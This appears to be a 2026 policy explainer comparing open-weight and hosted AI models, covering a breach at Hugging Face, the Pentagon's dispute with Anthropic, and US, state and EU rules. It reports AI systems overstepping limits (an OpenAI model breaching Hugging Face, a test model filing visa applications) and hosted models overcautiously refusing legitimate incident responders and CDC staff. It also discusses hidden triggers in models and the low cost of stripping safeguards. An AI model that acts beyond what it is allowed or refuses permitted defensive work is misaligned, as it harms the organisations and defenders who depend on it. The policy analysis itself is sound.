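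The lag may also be shorter in biology. CAISI had placed DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind overall, but the model scored 74% on FrontierScience, a test of expert-level physics, chemistry and biology, slightly above Opus 4.6's 72%. This result doesn't show that open-weight models are equally dangerous, because making a weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as scientific knowledge. AISI's gap study doesn't cover biology.

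Direct evidence is scarce because there has been no major attack of this kind to study. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could lead to one, and makes nine predictions that events could prove wrong. Estimates of marginal risk in biology are therefore still forecasts, whereas investigators can count some of the break-ins that people carry out with AI.

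People draw different conclusions from this uncertainty. Someone who thinks lab skills are the main obstacle will expect a published model to add little risk. Someone who thinks a single success could kill millions may want to keep the weights private even if it is unlikely, since publication is permanent. For the second person, a delay is useful mainly because it leaves time to decide whether to publish, for instance after the kind of testing Amodei proposes.

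Developers of open-weight models can filter dangerous biology material out of the training data, an option they largely lack for hacking. If every leading open-weight developer did this, it could keep some knowledge out of downloaded models for longer than a head start of a few months would.

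## What does provider control cost the people who depend on it?

A provider that can refuse a criminal's request, close an account or withdraw a model can do the same to customers who have broken no rules. Those customers may lose help in an emergency or lose a model their work relies on. Some also come to distrust a supplier that has so much control.

### Refused defenders

The best-documented case of a defender being refused help is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's servers, collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The attack left a log of more than 17,000 events. The company wanted to use AI agents to reconstruct the timeline and separate real damage from decoys, and first tried leading commercial models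 through their APIs.

When Hugging Face tried to use hosted models to investigate an attack, the providers' safeguards blocked its requests. An investigator has to show the model the attacker's commands and exploit code, which safety classifiers are designed to detect. Hugging Face wrote that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead, and says the analysis took hours when such work usually takes days.

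Hugging Face did not name the models that refused. Fortune (2026) mentions one unnamed American model, while *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in the story because it distributes open-weight models, but it also said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Running the model locally also kept the attack data and stolen credentials inside the company. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI said that one of its own models had caused the breach. If the investigators had used an OpenAI service, they would have unknowingly sent evidence to the company whose model they were investigating.

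OpenAI helped Hugging Face investigate and repair the damage. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI also argued that models with strong hacking abilities could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's cooperation but called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

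OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing give only selected defenders models that refuse less. These programmes suit planned work, such as searching a company's own software for flaws, but are less useful to an organisation that discovers a break-in before it has applied. Since OpenAI approves particular projects, even an approved company might need further permission to analyse an attack. A provider could approve victims within hours, but attackers would then have a reason to pose as victims.

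Public health workers have had the same problem. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to make the model usable for the CDC's work. A federal agency can get this kind of help from a provider more easily than a small laboratory can.

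### When a model is withdrawn

Software that calls a hosted model stops working when the provider retires that model, unless the developer has already switched to another. Changing the model's name in the code is easy, but prompts that work well with one model may work badly with its successor, so a careful developer has to repeat tests and often rewrite prompts.

Researchers can become unable to repeat an experiment when a provider withdraws the model they used. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would close access to Codex, an early code-writing model whose name the company later reused for its coding tool. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that about a hundred papers had used the model and that nobody would be able to reproduce their results. After the criticism, OpenAI agreed to keep Codex available to researchers.

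Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. In November 2025 it also committed to preserving the weights of these models for as long as the company exists. That commitment makes it possible to bring a retired model back, but it gives researchers no right to use the model in the meantime. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, though it kept the model in its API.

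A provider's promise of notice cannot protect customers from a government order. One such order made Fable 5 unavailable within hours in June 2026. In February, federal agencies had lost access to Claude almost as suddenly, after President Trump told them to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, the agency in charge of nuclear weapons told teams to pause work that used it, and the health department said it would disable Claude and told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The health department apparently did not yet know which of its work relied on the model.

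### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Trump's order came out of a dispute over who decides how the military may use Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the model since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Claude Gov's terms allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

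In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. It argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that such surveillance violated fundamental rights.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The Pentagon then gave its departments up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

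The government argued that it could not rely on a supplier that might interfere with its operations. In a memo, Emil Michael, an under secretary, warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December 2025 that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either restriction. The government also feared that Anthropic had built undisclosed guardrails into its products to enforce its own moral views, according to Lawfare, a legal publication. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) writes that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology.

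According to evidence that the government did not rebut in the California case, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down Claude Gov once it is on the Pentagon's systems, and cannot see the prompts. An update requires a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. A monitoring program records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The two restrictions existed only in the contract. The fear of interference during an operation would be reasonable with an ordinary hosted model, which its provider can change at any time.

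#### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly in Anthropic's favour on August 27. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had illegally punished it for criticising official views on AI.

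Lin thought the government's conduct was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a new contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close". In April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its most capable model at the time. Lin also noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

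On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result in a 2–1 decision. It applied a 2018 law that defines supply chain risk partly as the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product's design to "deny" its operation. Anthropic argued that the law was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors. The majority instead gave the words their neutral dictionary meanings, so the risk depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court.

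Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorised functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic's lack of remote access only partly addresses this fear, because the company trains each new version and could train it to refuse certain military tasks. The Pentagon might discover such refusals in testing, but no known test can rule out every hidden behaviour.

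But the same is true of any supplier's model. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models, so the only reason left for singling out Anthropic was the government's distrust of the company.

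The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, read the 2018 law as covering "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce contractual limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. If she is right, AI companies have a reason not to state their limits openly, even though customers need to know them before they depend on a model.

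The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and the work contractors do for it. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

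### How much self-hosting helps

Defenders can largely avoid refusals by self-hosting an open-weight model, which means running it on servers they control. No outside classifier screens the evidence they give the model, and they can remove the model's own refusals. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident.

Keeping a backup model ready is expensive. Suppose an organisation needs eight data-centre processors to run GLM-5.2 and can rent them for $3 an hour each. Running them all year would cost about $210,000, while three days of emergency use would cost $1,728. If the organisation rents only in an emergency, staff still have to prepare and test the setup beforehand, and the attack data goes to a cloud company's machines.

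Smaller organisations may have to accept a weaker model. One reader of Hugging Face's post asked whether a company with little hardware could make do with a Qwen model of 27 billion weights. Another replied that four "sparks", probably Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computers, could run GLM-5.2. Four of these have 512 gigabytes of memory in total, but the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 needs about 750 gigabytes. Only a more heavily quantized copy would fit, and it might miss things that the full model would catch.

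Self-hosting also protects users when a provider retires a model. Researchers can repeat an experiment on the same weights years later if they can still run the software. Users without the hardware get part of this benefit from third-party hosts, because if one host drops an open-weight model, another can offer it. But hosts may still drop an old model that few customers use, and a new host may run it differently.

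Owning a copy of a model doesn't protect users from a legal ban on using it. If Trump's order had named an open-weight model, the agencies would have had to stop using it too. This matters to American companies that rely on Chinese models, because some US officials were reportedly considering a ban in July 2026.

Self-hosting helps least when the problem is mistrust. The Pentagon already had a fixed copy of Claude that Anthropic could not reach, which is much of what self-hosting provides. An open-weight model with a permissive licence would also remove the contractual limits and let the Pentagon retrain it without permission. But the Pentagon would still have to trust whoever trained the original weights. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and a hidden trigger planted by a foreign adversary is much closer to what Congress had in mind when it wrote the law at issue in the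 California case. Amazon's Ergo avoids that problem but is further behind the best proprietary models.

For many lawful uses, it matters little if a model is a few months behind the best ones. GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse the Hugging Face attack, although it trailed the best proprietary models at hacking. A weaker model is a bigger disadvantage for a company trying to find security flaws before criminals do.

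Self-hosters also take over the provider's security work. They have to update the software that runs the model, control who can use it and watch for misuse by their own staff. Files from outside can be dangerous too, as when the attacker got into Hugging Face through software that loads datasets. A small team may do this work worse than a large provider would, and its confidential data could then be less safe on its own server.

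A provider that finds a fault in its service can correct it for every customer, but a self-hoster has to discover the fault, work out whether it lies in the weights or the setup, and fix it. The only fix the developer offers may be a new model. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2. Anyone who switched to it had to repeat their tests, much as they would after a provider retired a hosted model, but they could keep running GLM-5.2 until the tests were done.

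## How do laws and governments treat the two kinds of release?

Most laws on advanced AI apply to the company that trains a model, whether it hosts the model or publishes the weights. They require developers to publish much about how they manage risk, but none gives customers a way to check which model is answering them. Some of the requirements also depend on the developer still being able to monitor or withdraw the model, which it can't do with downloaded copies.

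### From monitoring to encouragement

In the executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), President Biden asked the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, carried out the study. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), found too little evidence either to justify restricting such models or to rule out restricting them later. NTIA advised the government to gather evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs and be ready to act.

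In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule to control exports of the most powerful proprietary models' weights. The rule exempted weights that anyone could download and the weights of proprietary models weaker than the best open-weight model. The Trump administration revoked Biden's order that month and dropped the export rule in May, before companies had to comply with it.

The US government then began to promote open weights. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), leaves the choice between open and closed release to the developer and calls for a supportive environment for open models. CAISI now does much of the monitoring that NTIA recommended, including tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. But no federal rule specifies a test result that would lead the government to restrict the publication of weights.

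### What the state laws make public

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report whenever they release a new or "substantially modified" model. The report summarises their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false statement about these risks.

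SB 53 does not require outside checks of the hosted service. It also lets each large developer explain in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A new system prompt, a retrained classifier or heavier quantization might not count as substantial, so a provider could make many of the changes that affect customers without publishing a report.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The definition is narrow. Stolen weights count only if the theft leads to death or injury, and a bug that makes answers worse does not count. Members of the public can also report incidents. The state keeps individual reports confidential and will publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

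New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows California's law but allows only 72 hours to report incidents. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers can already register with the state.

Illinois's SB 315 is broadly similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor with access to the company's systems could examine logs, routing and classifiers that customers never see. But Anthropic's 2025 routing fault was over within six weeks, so a yearly audit would catch a similar fault only if the auditor reviewed past logs. Customers would learn of it only if the developer or the state published the finding.

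All three laws target companies that train frontier models, so they largely don't cover a company that only hosts someone else's open-weight model. If that host sells a small model under a large one's name, it may be violating the general law against deceptive advertising, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces. The commission would need evidence of the substitution, and statistical tests of the endpoint could provide some.

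### The European Union's right to inspect

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

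The Commission can also demand access to a model through its API or to its source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. This is the strongest right of inspection that any rule described here gives outsiders, but it does not extend to customers.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the Act. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk and update the report if later changes undermine their case that the risk is acceptable. They also monitor the model after release and give independent evaluators free access to it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report stolen weights. They publish summaries of their reports only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. Meta declined to sign in 2025 and has to show in some other way that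 it complies.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should set up controls on its models, have an internal team and an independent outside auditor check that they work, and have a board committee receive the reports.

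The controls apply "during training and deployment", according to the text quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), so they should cover a hosted model after its release. The auditor assesses the controls but does not necessarily confirm that customers get the advertised model. The findings go to the company's own board, and the accord does not require anyone to publish them.

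Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Auditors who start before the standards exist will also have little to measure the company against.

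The government is building a separate system for incident reports. In October, after an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, the government's AI task force warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) attributes the account of the visa incident to a State Department spokesman. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, will design the system. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

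| Rule | Outside check of the hosted model | Changes after release | Incident reports | What users see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None required | New report if the developer considers the change substantial | To the state within 15 days | Frameworks, model reports and yearly incident summaries |
| New York RAISE Act | None required | Much as in California | To the state within 72 hours | Safety frameworks |
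| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit of the developer from 2028 | May come up at the next audit | Much as in the other two states | Safety frameworks |
| EU AI Act and code | The Commission can demand access; the code adds independent evaluators | Updated report to the AI Office | To the AI Office, within 2 to 15 days under the code | A summary of the training data, and sometimes of safety reports |
| White House Accord | An auditor assesses the company's controls | Controls continue during deployment | None in the accord itself | Nothing required |

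### How the rules fit open weights

The EU exempts some open-weight developers from part of its rules. If they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use, they don't have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

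De Gregorio (2025) warned in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that the term "free and open-source" was ambiguous. If it required developers to publish their training data, almost no leading open-weight model would qualify, but if publishing the weights was enough, dangerous models might escape scrutiny. Commission guidelines two months later partly resolved this by allowing developers to keep the data private but excluding licences that ban commercial use or impose conditions on companies with many users. Meta's Llama licence does not qualify because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. GLM-5.3's licence might not either, because it has an exception for cases above 10 billion dollars.

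The limit for systemic risk depends mainly on training computation, which a common rule of thumb estimates as:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, above the EU's threshold but below California's. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-V3 is the base for R1, which alarmed many policymakers in early 2025. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, and De Gregorio recommends relying more on capability tests because a computation limit can miss efficient but dangerous models.

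Other duties make little sense once a model's weights are published. The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the developer of an open-weight model can only take down its own download page. De Gregorio argues that vague duties to take "reasonable care" also implicitly favour closed models, because open-weight developers can't see or control how people use copies of their models.

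The code of practice makes some allowance for this. Developers must protect a model's weights only until they publish them, and a proprietary model is exempt from the security measures if a more capable model is already free to download. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code steers open-weight developers towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that use the model.

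The incident rules make no such allowance, and developers can report only the incidents they discover, so a state could receive many reports about hosted models and almost none about open-weight ones.

People who alter a published model usually have no duties as its developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on those duties only if the new training uses more than a third of the original computation. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Vonk estimated the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at $1,200. That might rent a data-centre processor for 600 hours, enough for around 10²¹ operations, which is less than a thousandth of the Llama threshold. Laws against hacking or making weapons still apply to anyone who misuses the altered model.

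### Does the June 2026 order reach open weights?

The White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for voluntary reviews of models with strong hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly set the limit at 90 days. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the White House pulled that draft after Trump reportedly worried that it would make it harder for American companies to compete with Chinese models.

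The order does not mention open weights, but its definition depends on what a model can do, not how the developer releases it. An American developer could therefore submit an open-weight model for review. The review would be especially useful for such a model, because the developer could still fix or withhold it. But a developer can skip the review, or publish the weights after a bad result. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence for the "publication, release, or distribution" of models. That wording does not affect other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

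Chinese developers have little reason to volunteer their models for testing. American officials can test the models anyway, as CAISI did with Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights, but the order gives officials no power to delay a release.

Outsiders can't assess how thorough the reviews are, because the government has kept the framework confidential. In September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) asked Trump in a coalition letter to publish it. Secrecy about the benchmark's tasks is easier to justify, since published tasks could give attackers ideas.

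### Limiting the use of Chinese models

In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. The best argument for the ban is that no test can rule out a hidden trigger, and a foreign adversary might have a reason to plant one. Companies that depend on Chinese models could also be stranded if the developers stopped publishing new ones.

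A ban would do little to stop criminals, and it would take models such as GLM-5.2 away from defenders like Hugging Face. A narrower rule could cover only government systems and critical infrastructure, where a hidden trigger would do the most damage, and let other companies weigh the risk themselves.

The US government has restricted foreign software before. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky, a Russian company, from selling or updating its antivirus software in the United States. The software lost much of its value without updates, but a downloaded model keeps working without its developer. A ban on Chinese models could force American hosts to drop them and might force Hugging Face, an American company, to remove the files. People could still download them from sites abroad, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

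### The bills before Congress

In December 2026, Congress had three major proposals to regulate frontier AI before it, none of them law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
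- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

None of them would override stronger state laws.

For open weights, the timing of the government's decision matters most, because a regulator can block a hosted model after launch but has to decide about an open-weight model before anyone downloads it. Schiff's approval requirement fits open weights best for this reason. But it would also give officials the most power to delay harmless models, and large companies can afford a long approval process more easily than small ones.

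Unlike customers, evaluators inside a company could see what it serves and how it changes the model. They couldn't monitor copies that people run themselves in the same way. Liability would give developers a reason to test a model before publishing it, but courts would have to decide how responsible a developer is for a copy that someone else has modified. Courts may begin to settle related questions without a new law. Duball reports a class action against OpenAI over its model's break-in at Hugging Face.

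American approval rules would not bind a Chinese company that publishes weights from China. If American developers faced long delays and Chinese ones did not, more users might turn to Chinese models. Supporters can answer that American companies still build the most capable models, so a rule that covers only those companies would cover the models in which dangerous new abilities usually appear first. The bills' prospects are uncertain because Trump still opposes federal legislation, according to Duball.

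### Releasing models by tested risk

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose basing how a model is released on its tested risk. Government institutes and experts in fields such as biosecurity would agree on the tests and risk thresholds. Developers could publish most models as they do now. If a model crossed a threshold but had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank shares medical data with approved scientists. Others could use it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that prevents access to the weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any form of open release.

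The proposal would replace each company's private judgment with a common standard. Özcan and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as a possible aid to weapons development, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure that risk, which is part of the case for shared tests.

Vetting researchers costs money, and one careless or dishonest recipient can make the weights public, as happened with the first LLaMA model in 2023. Licence terms offer little protection after that. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models even though the licence forbade it. They also acknowledge that strict thresholds could leave most of the world without the strongest models, the concentration of power that Seger worries about.

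De Gregorio would restrict dangerous abilities instead of whole models. A developer might publish most of a model but require identity checks for the parts that help with hacking. This would preserve more of the benefits of openness, but he acknowledges that it is technically difficult. Since current defences against tampering fail quickly, vetting the people who download a model is more practical for now.

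Both proposals depend on other countries, because if one developer publishes a model without limits, other developers' vetting of equally capable models protects very little. De Gregorio argues that the EU's law applies to any developer, wherever it is based, that makes a model available in the EU, for instance on Hugging Face. The Commission can fine a company that does business in Europe, but it has much less influence over one that doesn't. A developer can also write a licence that excludes Europeans, as Meta did with some Llama models, although they may still get the files.

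China's government has the most direct power over Chinese releases. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that these rules focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights rather than dangerous capabilities. They also noted in 2025 that China might eventually limit open releases to protect its strategic interests.
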